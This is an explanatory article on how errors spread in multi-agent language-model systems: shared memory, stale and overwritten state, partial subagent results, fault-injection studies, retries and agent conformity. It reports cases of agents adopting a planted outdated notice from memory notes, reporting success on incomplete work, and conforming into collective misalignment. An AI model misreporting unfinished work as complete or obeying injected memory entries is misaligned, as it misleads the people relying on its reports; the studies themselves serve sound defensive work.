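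These results weaken the case for passing on internal states, since a single number provided much of the benefit. But that number wasn't simple to produce, because it came from the model's internal scores for two designated tokens and both agents needed special training. Asking an ordinary model to add "confidence: 80%" to its message is a different and less promising method.

A number also leaves out the reason for the doubt. In the export example, the next agent could learn from "60%" that it should be careful, but it would need the original sentence to know that it should look for a second source or for audited accounts. Quoting that sentence next to the claim adds about a dozen words. Quotes in the library article had half-lives of only one to three retellings when models repeated them, so it is safer for the surrounding program to copy the quote unchanged into each message, much as the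 unchanged requirements survived every handoff in the tests by Sun and colleagues.

A link to the source takes even less space and lets a later agent write from the original, like the better-informed writers in Liu's experiment. The link helps only if an agent opens it. In the tests by Shekkizhar and colleagues described earlier, no agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

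None of these studies compares quotes, links, confidence scores and internal states on the same task, so the evidence for quotes and links is indirect. A clear advantage of quotes and links is that they can expose errors the first agent did not detect, such as the misread unit in the company report, which the extraction stage could have passed on with 99% confidence.

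## How does a wrong entry in shared memory or a file spread?

Agents can also pass on information by writing it to a place that others read, instead of sending it to a particular agent. The entry stays there until something changes or removes it. Blackboards, shared memories and intermediate files all work this way.

A blackboard is a shared workspace where several programs post partial results and use each other's. The idea became well known through Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s. Its programs specialised in sounds, syllables, words and phrases, and none called another directly. Each monitored the blackboard and added a hypothesis when it found something it could use, so a hypothesis about one word could lead to one about the whole phrase. The blackboard could hold competing hypotheses at the same time, because each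 had a rating and links to the hypotheses that supported it.

Shared memory in today's agent systems is often a database of short texts that agents search by meaning. Intermediate files are the drafts, tables and notes that one stage leaves for the next. Coding agents, for example, keep notes about a project. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and found that all of them load these notes as instructions in the next session. A wrong line in the notes therefore becomes part of the agent's instructions, as did the outdated notice that Xie and colleagues inserted and almost every agent adopted.

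Unlike a message, an entry in a shared store often has no recorded author or date, and its writer can't know who will read it. Suppose the extraction stage in the company-report example also saves "Revenue: €48.2 billion" to a shared memory. An agent writing an industry overview may find it in March, and another choosing suppliers may find it in June. Correcting the original report would help neither of them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, warns that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence, because a search may rank it higher and nothing marks it as expired.

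### How often developers report such problems

For *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected 22,848 closed issues (problem reports and feature requests) from 21 GitHub projects and kept the 944 that concerned multi-agent systems. Memory and state accounted for 14.7% of these, or about 139, second only to orchestration and execution at 22.0%.

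Within that category, the most common types were lost context, with 42 issues, and inconsistent state, with 36. One developer reported that the second agent in a sequence often couldn't see what the first had stored. Another found that updates from agents running in parallel were missing from the final state.

These are shares of reported issues, so they don't show how often running systems fail. They probably also overrepresent faults that people can see, because an agent that can't find an entry may stop or give an odd answer, whereas one that reads a wrong entry carries on.

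### An old value read as current

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives the example of several agents that share a record of a trip:

1. The flight agent reads the date, 14 June, and spends several seconds drafting a booking.
2. Meanwhile, the traveller uses another agent to change the date to 21 June.
3. The flight agent submits its booking for 14 June.

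No component malfunctioned, but the booking now contradicts the record. Khan calls this stale generation and defines it by the order of events. Agent A reads a value, agent B writes a different one, and A then commits work based on the old value:

*read*(A) < *write*(B) < *write*(A)

Databases have the same problem, but they can usually lock the data for the short time an operation takes. A language model may need seconds or minutes between reading and writing, which leaves much more time for the data to change.

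In Khan's tests with GPT-4o, stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the workload. Khan designed the workloads to produce such differences, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Another test used six scenarios based on public examples for agent frameworks. Stale generation occurred in 90 of the 100 sessions in which a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace, and in none of the 500 sessions without shared state.

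Some stale values are harmless. The share of flagged cases in which the newer value would have changed the agent's decision ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the agent's role. Khan also found that the frameworks LangGraph and Letta generally refresh the state just before the model generates output, although LangGraph agents running in parallel can still work from an old version. How often this happens in production is unknown.

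### Two agents write at once

Suppose a file lists three risks to a company, and agents A and B both read it. A adds a currency risk and saves the file. B, still working from the original version, adds a lawsuit and saves over A's version, which erases the currency risk. Engineers call this a lost update. The file still looks complete, so a later reader has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

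In the tests for *Ring-0 by Default*, all three coding agents could overwrite another program's edit when they wrote through the command line. Only Claude Code's own file-writing tool blocked the write if the file had changed since the agent read it. But when real models did the work, the other program's edit survived in all 99 valid runs because the models reread the file first or only added to the end. There is no guarantee that later models will do the same.

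LangGraph stops with an error if two parallel agents write to the same field and the developer hasn't specified how to merge their values. Khan found mentions of this error in 34 projects by other developers. In other cases, LangGraph overwrites an accumulated value without an error, so searching for error messages can't find them. Khan also reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

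Agents can interfere with each other even when neither overwrites the other's work. In an example from *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), one agent deletes a definition because it sees that no code uses it. At the same time, another agent sees the definition and adds code that uses it. Each edit is reasonable on its own, but together they break the program.

*CoAgent* (2026) recorded a similar case on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run services together. Agent A had to repair three services that were running the wrong software version. Agent B had to make a trial copy of one of them, and B read the version number just before A corrected it. A had listed the faulty services before the copy existed, so it didn't repair the copy. A's final check showed the copy, but A judged it to be outside its task. Both agents reported success. If either agent had finished before the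 other began, the copy would have had the right version.

The message history can also show tool calls in a different order from the one in which they took effect. LangGraph's standard tool runner starts several calls at once, so a fast call can take effect before a slower one that was meant to come first. In Khan's tests, which simulated the tools' delays, this happened in 24 of the 33 turns with several calls, and live traffic went to a database that didn't exist yet. The message history showed the intended order in all 33 turns.

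### Contradictory entries that both survive

A user tells an assistant that they play tennis every Sunday, and later that they now play every other Sunday. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) uses this case to test whether a memory system returns the new schedule. A system that only adds entries will keep both statements. They cover the same subject in almost the same words, so a search by meaning can return either or both. If the entries have no dates, an agent booking a court can't tell which is current.

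Contradictions can also appear during an update, when a reader gets one part of the memory from before the change and another from after it. *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory* (2026) measured this under a steady load of requests. Without protection, 1.66% of 12,010 reads returned contradictory versions when writes were spaced out, and 2.36% did when writes came in bursts. With either of two controls on reading, all 24,020 reads were complete and consistent.

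If each read had an independent 2% chance of returning a contradiction, an agent that reads the memory fifty times during a task would meet at least one in about 64% of tasks.

### A conclusion that outlives its evidence

Suppose an agent summarises the company report for the shared memory as "A dominant supplier, suitable as main contractor." Someone later corrects the revenue entry to €48.2 million. The summary doesn't mention revenue and has no link to the entry, so it stays the same. The next agent to search for contractors finds a recommendation based only on the old revenue figure.

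*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a worse case, in which an agent's saved conclusion leads it to repeat its mistake. A brief network fault makes the agent believe that Database-3 has crashed. It shuts the database down and notes that all traffic should go to Database-1. An engineer restores Database-3 but does not change the agent's memory. When the agent resumes, it reads in its memory that Database-3 has crashed and shuts the database down again.

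Deleting only the conclusion can fail too. In tests for *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), researchers deleted a travel itinerary from an assistant's memory and confirmed it was gone. After the assistant had been idle for 11 minutes, an entry reappeared. The original conversation was still available, so the system could extract the information again. *Ring-0 by Default* found that deleting a note file didn't remove the note, because the session transcript already contained a copy.

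### What a clean-looking summary can carry

An entry may influence later agents even after the original text is gone. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, using hostile language instead of factual errors. They simulated each of 200 online discussions twice with GPT-4o-mini, changing only whether the first agent to reply was hostile or constructive. A classifier scored each message for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the limit.

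After a hostile start, later agents' messages scored 0.268 higher on average when the agents read the full transcript, but the difference was 0.012 when they read only a running summary. Every summary passed the classifier. A summary might mention that the discussion had become heated, without repeating any insults.

The researchers also compared only the replies that followed summaries the classifier had passed:

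gap = average toxicity after a hostile start − average toxicity after a neutral start

This gap was 0.097 for agents that read only the summary. Every summary had passed, so the restriction excluded nothing, and it is unclear why the gap is eight times the average difference of 0.012. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Without any defence, a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, had a gap of only 0.015, even when agents also saw the message they were answering.

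When GPT-4o-mini agents saw both the summary and that message, the gap was 0.140. Rewriting the finished summary reduced the gap only to 0.086, while cleaning each message before summarising reduced it to less than 0.001. Wang and colleagues conclude that cleaning has to come before summarising. Their conclusion is sensible, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit of cleaning first, because doing so also removed hostile text from the message the agents read directly.

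The same order makes sense for facts, since deleting "€48.2 billion" from a finished summary would leave "dominant supplier" in place.

In *Memory Contagion*, Zewen Liu (2026) studied how a preference can spread through stored examples. One agent answered questions, and an evaluator biased towards long answers chose which ones to keep. A second agent then used the stored answers as a guide. Liu measured the distance between the second agent's results with the biased memory and its results with an unbiased one, where zero means the bias had no effect.

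The distance was 13.18 for an older DeepSeek model, and 2.03 when a language model had summarised the memory, probably because summaries shorten long answers. It was zero for a newer DeepSeek model and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the Claude result comes from a single run. A preference for answers that cite authorities didn't spread in any of 15 controlled runs. The abstract lists a distance of 11.45 for that preference, but this figure comes from one early run that Liu couldn't reproduce. Memory contagion has therefore been demonstrated in one older model, but hasn't been established as a general weakness of agents with memory.

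### Versions and levels of consistency

Version numbers can prevent many lost updates. With each write, the agent includes the version number of the entry it read, and the store rejects the write if the entry has changed since. The agent then rereads the entry and tries again. Another method is to lock the entry so that other agents have to wait.

In Khan's tests, checking for changes before each write raised token use by about 8% on one workload and had no clear effect on the others. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens as no protection with GPT-4o, and up to 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The check has to cover agents that only read as well as those that write. A version that skipped read-only agents let through stale results in 3% of sessions on one workload.

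Khan also arranged the possible guarantees in a hierarchy. Each level keeps the guarantees of the level before and adds one more:

| Level | What it newly rules out |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing |
| L1 | Work based on a value that another agent has since changed |
| L2 | Results that depend on withdrawn work |
| L3 | Actions that take effect in a different order from the one intended |
| L4 | Calls to a tool that someone removed after the agent chose it |

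Computer-checked proofs show that each level is achievable and stricter than the one before. Khan ran L1 and L2 with live language models, but tested the programs for L3 and L4 mainly on artificial schedules. In the L2 test, supervisor agents withdrew their plans in 120 sessions. With the L2 program running, no result based on a withdrawn plan survived in any of these sessions, but such results did survive without it.

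None of these levels ensures that an entry is correct. If the extraction stage saves €48.2 billion and every agent reads the latest version, the memory is consistent, but the figure is still wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### Recording authors and replacing old entries

Correcting a false entry is easier if the memory records who wrote it, when, and what it was based on. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested these records in MemClaw, a memory service they built. They wrote 50 chains of four entries, with each entry naming the one it came from. The service let them trace all 50 chains back to the start, with the right author at every step. Each step typically took about 0.3 seconds.

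This shows that the service keeps the links it receives. The test program wrote those links itself, so the test doesn't show that agents would supply them. The researchers also had to slow their writes, because the service rejected any beyond ten per second and earlier runs had lost parts of chains that way.

When two entries contradict each other, MemClaw marks the older one as outdated and links the newer one to it. The old text remains available for investigation, but readers can see that it no longer applies. MemClaw did this correctly in all 90 cases where it accepted both conflicting entries, but in only 98 of the 200 tests overall.

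The main reason was a filter for duplicates, which rejected 206 of the 400 writes before the check for contradictions could run. "The service runs in Frankfurt" and "The service runs in Dublin" are nearly identical, so the filter can reject a correction as a duplicate and leave only the old value in place. Some of the rejections came from repetitive wording in the test, and the researchers couldn't fully separate the two causes.

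Restricting which agents can read an entry can also limit how far a wrong one spreads. In one test of MemClaw, 72 of 164 searches returned an entry meant for a different group of agents, although in another test none of 80 did. Agents could also fetch another group's entry directly if they knew its number, until the developers fixed this during the study. Margalit and colleagues tested their own product and didn't compare it with any other.

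### Removing what followed from a false premise

Marking one entry as outdated does not remove the conclusions other agents have already drawn from it. He and Yu propose semantic rollback, which removes those conclusions too, as part of a design called epistemic state replication. All agents in this design share a permanent log of observations, but each can keep its own summaries and conclusions if they are compatible with the others'. Every conclusion is stored with its date and a list of the observations and earlier conclusions that support it. Xie and colleagues recorded the origins of claims in messages for a similar purpose.

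If *p* is the false premise, the entries to remove are *p* itself and its descendants:

Desc(*p*) = {*b* : *p* is in *J*\*(*b*)}

Here *J*\*(*b*) is everything that conclusion *b* depends on, directly or through other conclusions. In the database example, the rollback works like this:

1. The system identifies "Database-3 has crashed" as the false premise.
2. It follows the links and finds "Route all traffic to Database-1", along with anything that depends on that.
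3. It marks all of these as inactive, so agents no longer act on them.
4. If a removed conclusion also had valid support, a language model tries to derive it again from that support alone. The system restores it only if a verifier approves, and gives it a new list of reasons.

The fourth step keeps the system from discarding too much. In the company report, withdrawing the misread revenue figures would remove the 40% market share and "dominant supplier". It would also remove the 12% growth rate, which is correct but came from the same figures, so an agent would have to recalculate it from the accounts.

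He and Yu simulated five agents managing 100 small services. They made the agents believe that a database had crashed, then reversed the resulting actions. When they restored only the database, the agents made an average of 6.4 further mistakes per fault, mostly shutting it down again. With semantic rollback, the average was 0.15.

This is weak evidence because the figures come from a single recorded run by the system's own designers, who didn't keep the exact prompts or the fault rate and describe the results as illustrative. The comparison was also easy because the other agents received no correction. Simply adding "Database-3 is running; the earlier report was wrong" to their memory might have prevented many of the repeated shutdowns.

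Semantic rollback also depends on complete links between each entry and the reasons for it. If an agent relied on the revenue figure but didn't list it as a reason for "dominant supplier", rollback won't remove the phrase. Someone must also notice that the premise is false before rollback can start, and rollback can't undo an email that an agent has already sent.

A simpler design would write each summary from the stored evidence, as the earlier experiments with short notes suggested, and write it again when the evidence changes. *MemForest* (2026) recommends keeping evidence and summaries apart because, when a memory system keeps revising its own text, each revision determines which evidence survives. It also found that when agents gave wrong answers, the evidence they needed was often still in memory. Linking each summary to its evidence would also show which summaries to rewrite when a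 source turns out to be wrong.

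## What happens when a subagent fails or returns only part of its work?

A multi-agent system can also make errors because information is missing. Suppose an orchestrator is vetting a supplier. One subagent reads the accounts, another reads press coverage, and a third searches the records of five courts for lawsuits. The court search fails, and the orchestrator writes "no known litigation" in the final report. It read its inputs correctly, but it knew of no litigation because it had no results from the courts.

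### What the orchestrator receives

After a problem with the court search, the orchestrator could receive any of these:

- an explicit failure, such as an error message
- silence
- an empty result, such as a list with no entries
- a partial result that looks whole
- a late result.

An explicit failure is the easiest to handle, because it shows that something is missing. In Anthropic's Claude Code, if an API error (a failure in the service that runs the model) stops a subagent before it has written any text, the main agent gets a message that the subagent "terminated early", with the details. According to the documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, such an error never arrives as the subagent's result, so nobody can mistake "rate limit reached" for a finding. The orchestrator may still go ahead with the report, because the user wants one, two of the three results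 are good, and a language model can easily write a fluent paragraph about litigation without the third.

When a subagent returns nothing, the orchestrator can't distinguish a crash from a lost message or a slow search. It needs a deadline for responses, but setting it too short discards good work and setting it too long delays everyone. In its June 2025 account of building a research system, Anthropic said the lead agent waited for each group of subagents to finish, so one slow search could block the whole system. Running subagents in the background would remove the wait, but Anthropic expected this to make it harder to coordinate results, keep state consistent and deal with errors that spread.

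Claude Code now runs most subagents in the background, so late results are normal. In the Agent SDK, the main agent first gets the status "async_launched", which only confirms that the subagent has started, and receives the report in a later turn. A late report does harm if the orchestrator has already acted without it, and Shekkizhar et al. saw agents file their work before a colleague's reply arrived. Nested subagents can also report late. In the SDK, a subagent doesn't wait for background subagents it started, so if one of them takes longer, its report goes to the main agent and is missing from the parent subagent's summary.

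A partial result can look complete. For example, the court subagent might run out of steps after searching two of the five courts and write "one lawsuit, settled in 2024", which doesn't show that three courts were left unsearched. Claude Code marks a subagent's output as partial when the subagent reaches its turn limit. If an API error cuts off a subagent while the main agent is waiting for it, Claude Code returns any text already written with a note that the task is unfinished. But a program can add these labels only when it can detect why the work stopped. If a subagent searches two courts and ends the task as though it were finished, its output is returned as an ordinary result.

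Throwing away unfinished work avoids this confusion but wastes whatever was good in it. Earlier versions of Claude Code discarded a response if a server error interrupted it, and reported the whole turn as an error. Claude Code now keeps the finished part and warns that the response may be incomplete.

### "Nothing was found" or "the search did not run"

An empty list of lawsuits is informative only if the search ran, reached the right records, used the supplier's correct name and covered the right years. Otherwise, the list may be empty even if the supplier has been sued. The website may have been down, or a developer may have forgotten to give the subagent the search tool. In the Agent SDK, a subagent that lacks a tool works without it, and no error appears.

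If a failed search returns the same empty list as a search that found nothing, the orchestrator has to repeat more searches to find what it missed. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 suppliers have a lawsuit, and that the search fails for 200 suppliers at random but is otherwise accurate. The orchestrator then gets about 920 empty lists: 900 for suppliers with no lawsuit and about 20 for suppliers whose lawsuits it missed. To find the missed lawsuits, it has to check all 920 or so suppliers again, whereas it would only have to repeat 200 searches if the failed ones were marked "did not run".

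Anthropic had a similar problem with its research system. Users complained that agents were "not finding obvious information", and the developers couldn't tell whether the agents had used bad queries, chosen poor sources or run into failing tools. They could diagnose these cases only after adding full tracing of what the agents did.

How an agent describes missing information matters for the same reason. A reader of the antitrust memo described earlier would take "not provided" as a fact about the other parties and wouldn't realize that the lead agent had never asked.

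### 15,882 deliberate faults

To measure what happens when messages between agents fail, Zhou and colleagues ran teams more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks. The tasks included shopping, running an online shop, answering questions about a forum, repairing software and doing office work. Messages passed through four points:

1. The controller gives the task to the first agent.
2. An agent sends a request for work or for a tool.
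3. The tool's result, or observation, comes back.
4. A worker hands its evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the decision.

The researchers caused no faults at the first point because one there could stop the team from starting. In the main experiment, they dropped requests at the second point and caused five kinds of fault at the fourth: dropping the evidence, holding it past a deadline, removing part of it, changing its content and replacing it with an old message. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in task failure.

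The 80.2% figure counts some runs with correct answers as failures, because some tasks also required the expected evidence to arrive. In one forum task, the verifier accepted a message that was missing three pieces of evidence, and the run counted as a failure even though the answer was correct. This rule is reasonable for work that someone may have to justify later, but it makes missing evidence look more harmful than a test of answers alone would. The figure also includes runs that would have failed without any fault.

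How visible a failure was depended on what the fault left behind. Most of the silent failures, the 20.7% mentioned earlier, came from a single type of fault:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence changed | 26.3% |
| Old message in place of the new one | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost | 0% |
| Deadline missed | 0% |

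A fault can be more dangerous when it destroys less of a message. An agent that gets no evidence has nothing to work on, so the run stops or reports a problem, but with two-thirds of the evidence the agent can do its job as usual.

The damage also depended on the task. In the team with the most spare capacity, changed evidence caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software repairs. Missing evidence caused all software repairs to fail, compared with 53.0% of shopping runs. Zhou and colleagues explain that the software task required explicit evidence for the final decision, whereas the shopping agent might already have completed the purchase or other action before the fault occurred.

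### Why a second path helped so much

Zhou and colleagues compared three teams. In the sequential team, a planner instructed a worker, a verifier checked the worker's evidence, and a last agent made the decision. In the hierarchical team, a supervisor both instructed the worker and judged its evidence. The flat team was the sequential team plus a direct link that carried the worker's evidence to the agent making the decision.

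Under faults, the flat team succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential team in 3.3% and the hierarchical team in 3.2%. The flat team's direct link explains nearly all of the difference. Faults at the evidence handoff affected the main route, but the direct link still carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault. When the evidence disappeared from the main route, the flat team's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential team's. The teams differed by less than one point when a fault struck before the two routes split, because both routes then lost the same information.

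The experiment therefore shows that the flat team's advantage came from having a second route to the evidence, not from treating agents as equals. The 50-point gap also reflects the choice of faults, since five of the six types struck where the flat team had a spare copy.

Some teams recovered without a second path because they were still working when the fault occurred. In the shop administration tasks, agents read tables in a loop. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs in which a sequential or hierarchical team lost an observation. In 82 of them, the agents later received another table, and 74 of these runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. In the 110 matching runs where the evidence handoff was lost instead, the loop had already ended, and no agent called another tool.

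Changing the model helped much less than adding the path. Across 1,408 matched cases, switching to the flat team recovered 19.3% to 27.0% of failures, depending on the starting point, while switching between models recovered 0.2% to 4.5%. The flat team helped less here than in the main results, probably because more of these faults occurred before the routes divided.

The choice of model probably mattered so little because no model can use evidence it never receives. But the three models tested were DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 might more often notice a gap and ask for the missing material, at least in a team that lets them.

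The direct link also did little to reduce silent failures. An extra copy is of limited use if no agent notices that the other one is incomplete. In the runs with complete detection records, the link cut the failure rate from 94.6% to 32.1%, but silent failures fell only from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%. They made up about half of the failures that remained.

### Sending again and fetching again

Zhou and colleagues then tested two ways to protect a team. The first resends lost requests and messages and ignores duplicates. A sender can't always tell whether a message was lost or only its confirmation, so resending an order without ignoring duplicates could buy the same goods twice.

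The second method checks whether the evidence contains what the task requires. If something is missing or inconsistent, the program fetches it again from the source.

Resending and checking the evidence fixed different failures. Of the 106 runs that failed without protection, resending fixed 72 and checking fixed the other 34. Resending raised success from 0% to 100% when messages were lost or duplicated. Checking raised it from 55.6% to 100% when part of the evidence was missing. In a separate test on forum questions, checking raised success from 44.4% to 77.8%, the same rate as without faults.

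Fetching again works only if the new copy arrives undamaged. The researchers tested this by extending the fault to more of the routes, with 18 runs of each team in each condition:

| Where the fault struck | Sequential team, unprotected → protected | Flat team, unprotected → protected |
|---|---|---|
| First handoff only | 0 → 18 successes | 18 → 18 |
| First handoff and every new delivery | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
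| All routes | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Copying corrupted evidence also copies the corruption, so the program has to retrieve the evidence from the source again. It also needs a definition of complete evidence. In the supplier case, a check could catch the missing courts only if someone had specified that there were five.

This kind of protection doesn't have to add much work. A program that fetched evidence again only when the check failed made two fewer web requests (13% to 15%) per fault-free run than one that always fetched it twice. The two programs succeeded equally often.

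### Why retrying often doesn't help

Retrying is the usual response to a failed step, and it works well when the cause is temporary. If a search has a 10% chance of timing out, and each attempt is independent of the others, three attempts all fail with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If the instructions name the wrong company, however, the third attempt searches for the wrong company too.

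*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared temporary faults with ones that persist in an agent's input. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through a chain of calculations, each using an earlier result, so a program could check every value. The researchers simulated five kinds of failure by changing the prompts, and ran each 30 times. They then repeated the test with the same calculations presented as a loan application that passed from an intake officer to a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager.

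| Failure | Correct final result, plain arithmetic | Correct final result, loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Tool error | 100% | 70% |
| Ambiguous instructions | 30% | 40% |
| Polluted context | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicting outputs from subagents | 0% | 0% |
| Premature action | 0% | 0% |

When the tool failed in the plain version, the failure was obvious, and the agent did the calculation by hand. With ambiguous instructions, it sometimes guessed the intended operation. The last three failures put a wrong value into the work without any error message, and the agent used it like any other number. Chen and colleagues call these latent failures.

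Retrying didn't repair these errors because the fault was still there when the system ran the step again. The system got the same error and took longer to detect that anything was wrong. Fixing such an error requires identifying the wrong value and replacing it before the step runs again.

When the researchers gave the agent the correct earlier value and permission to correct mistakes, it recovered from 67% of latent failures and ambiguous instructions combined. With permission alone, it recovered from only 8%. The agent could use a trusted value to make a repair, but it rarely found the error without one. This matches Zhou and colleagues' finding that recovery depended on evidence the fault hadn't reached.

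The zeros in the table shouldn't be read as failure rates for real teams, because they result partly from the test's design, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A single Claude agent played every stage, and a stage that receives only a wrong number often can't work out the right one. The pattern was nearly the same with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5, although Opus recovered from conflicting outputs in 10% of runs.

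The loan version adds less than the paper suggests. The rise from 30% to 40% for ambiguous instructions is three runs out of 30, which could easily be chance. The drop from 100% to 70% for tool errors is more convincing. It shows that an agent may fail to work around even an obvious fault when the same calculations appear in a business setting.

Anthropic's research system combined retries with regular checkpoints, so that an agent could resume from the point where an error occurred. Restarting a long task from the beginning would have been expensive. The developers also had the system tell the agent when a tool was failing and let it adapt. They reported that this worked "surprisingly well" but published no figures. Their finding fits the results for tool errors in *OrchestraBench*.

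In Claude Code, the main agent can also resume a subagent that stopped at its turn limit, and the subagent keeps its full history. In the court search, this lets the subagent go straight to the third court. Resuming helps less if the subagent misspelled the supplier's name at the start, because the history includes that mistake. If a court's website is down for the day, retrying only wastes time, so some designs use a circuit breaker to stop calling a component that keeps failing.

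### Results with a status attached

An orchestrator can choose between retrying, resuming and reporting a gap only if it knows what happened. One solution is to require a status in every result.

*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator that creates a new subagent for each part of a task. In the version for command-line work, a subagent finishes with the status "done" or "partial" and lists the steps that worked, the attempts that failed and why they failed. The next subagent starts on a fresh copy of the machine, so it has to repeat the successful steps from that list. A subagent that runs out of steps before reporting loses its work, so its prompt includes a warning to report in time.

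Under its instructions, the orchestrator must compare the work with the original task before accepting a status of "done". For example, if the task mentions what should happen when a user interrupts the program, the orchestrator should check that the subagent tested this. This check is necessary because the status is a claim by a language model. Under a separate prompt, a model also reviews the record of a subagent's actions and lists the requirements not yet met.

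One of the paper's examples shows how an orchestrator can use unfinished work. The task was to count how many figures in a museum's set of twelve zodiac animals had a visible hand. The fifth subagent timed out after finding that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves. The orchestrator told the sixth subagent that earlier analysis "suggested" this, which marked the finding as tentative and meant that no later subagent had to rediscover it. After further checks of the other figures, the orchestrator gave the correct answer, 11, on its tenth attempt.

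*HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether work has stopped and whether it has answered the question. Its planner divides a task into a tree of subtasks. Each finished subtask returns a summary, references to evidence and an outcome of "resolved" or "unresolved". A subtask that reaches its time limit returns what it has found and lists the remaining gaps.

A subtask counts as "completed" in either case, so tasks that depend on it can begin. A risk assessment that depends on the court search, for example, starts once the search has stopped, even if the search covered only two courts. This keeps one difficult subtask from blocking everything else. But the assessment then relies on partial evidence, and it will be misleading if the agent writing it takes "completed" to mean that the search covered every court. The summary has to mention the gap, and that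 mention can get lost like any other qualifier.

The planner uses the outcomes to decide whether the plan needs to change. If the current plan can't answer the question, the planner draws up a new one and keeps the evidence found so far. In one test, agents had to find a music blog's list of 24 songs. The first plan didn't locate the post. The second plan reused the albums found and the posts already ruled out under the first, added a search for the blog's weekly features, and found the right list. A version of the system that couldn't make a second plan gave the wrong song.

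The system replanned on 35 of 200 web research questions and got 27 of those right. Its overall accuracy was 92.0%, compared with 89.5% when it couldn't replan. That difference of five questions is too small to establish a benefit. Both versions kept the status labels, so the comparison doesn't show what the labels contribute by themselves.

If the system still has no answer when its budget runs out, it reports which requirements remain unresolved. A subagent searching court records might similarly return: "This result is partial. I searched two of five courts under the supplier's registered name and found one lawsuit, settled in 2024. The other three websites timed out." The orchestrator could then retry those three courts. If they were still unavailable, it could replace "no known litigation" with "no open lawsuits in two of five courts; the other three could not be searched".

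## Why do agents accept each other's mistakes?

An agent may build on another agent's wrong result for at least four reasons: it has no access to the source, its instructions tell it to use its input without questioning it, it defers to a majority or to a confident agent, or it checks the result and gets the check wrong. Several reasons can apply at once. In the company report, for example, the reviewer had no way to find the misread unit and had not been told to look for it.

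### When the receiver can't see the source

The *OrchestraBench* tests described earlier best separate this explanation from others, because permission to correct mistakes helped the agent far more when it also had a trusted earlier value. But access to a source isn't enough, since the agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied never went back to the source behind another agent's claim.

Sometimes only one agent has the decisive fact. Suppose four agents are choosing between two suppliers. All four know that supplier A is cheaper, but only one knows that A has lost its safety certificate. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers a test of this kind. *Why one AI is better than four #598* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) reports that teams from most model families chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs, while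 a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was the exception, at about 85%.

The difficulty of the decision was therefore not the problem. Either the agents with private facts didn't insist on them, or the others heard them and still preferred the apparent consensus. The success rates alone can't show which happened.

### When the instructions are to build on the input

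In tests by Huang and colleagues, telling every agent that it could challenge what it received undid most of the damage from a faulty coder. In *OrchestraBench*, permission alone did little. The likely reason for the difference is that permission to object helps when the receiver has some way of seeing the error. A tester can find a bug by reading the code, but a wrong number in a chain of sums looks like any other number.

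An agent's role can also require it to answer when it has nothing to base an answer on. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* compared five ways of organising copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which forecast 100 events from the betting site Polymarket without web search. One of the three questions on which the set-ups disagreed most was whether the Buffalo Bills would beat a points spread of 7.5. Four set-ups answered 50%, in effect declining to forecast. The fifth, a pipeline, answered 25%, and the Bills beat the spread.

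The researchers say the pipeline's last stage had to give a number once the earlier stages had produced any analysis, however empty. That explanation is plausible, but one game can't show that 25% was a bad forecast. The pipeline also had the best average score of the five set-ups.

### When the others agree

A lone dissenter often has good reason to give way. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the rest. Four answer yes and one answers no. The probability of this split is

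- 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.072 if yes is correct
- 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.006 if no is correct.

If both answers were equally likely beforehand, yes is correct with probability 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.006), or about 93%, so the dissenter should switch. But if three of the four copied the fourth, there are only two independent opinions and the chance is 50%, even though the dissenter still sees four matching answers.

Language models also conform when they have nothing to learn from each other. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents chose between two meaningless options and came to agree, although nobody rewarded or requested agreement. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Each agent's choice depended on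 its own bias and on a pull towards the majority, and that pull could keep a whole population in a position that conflicted with its members' individual alignment.

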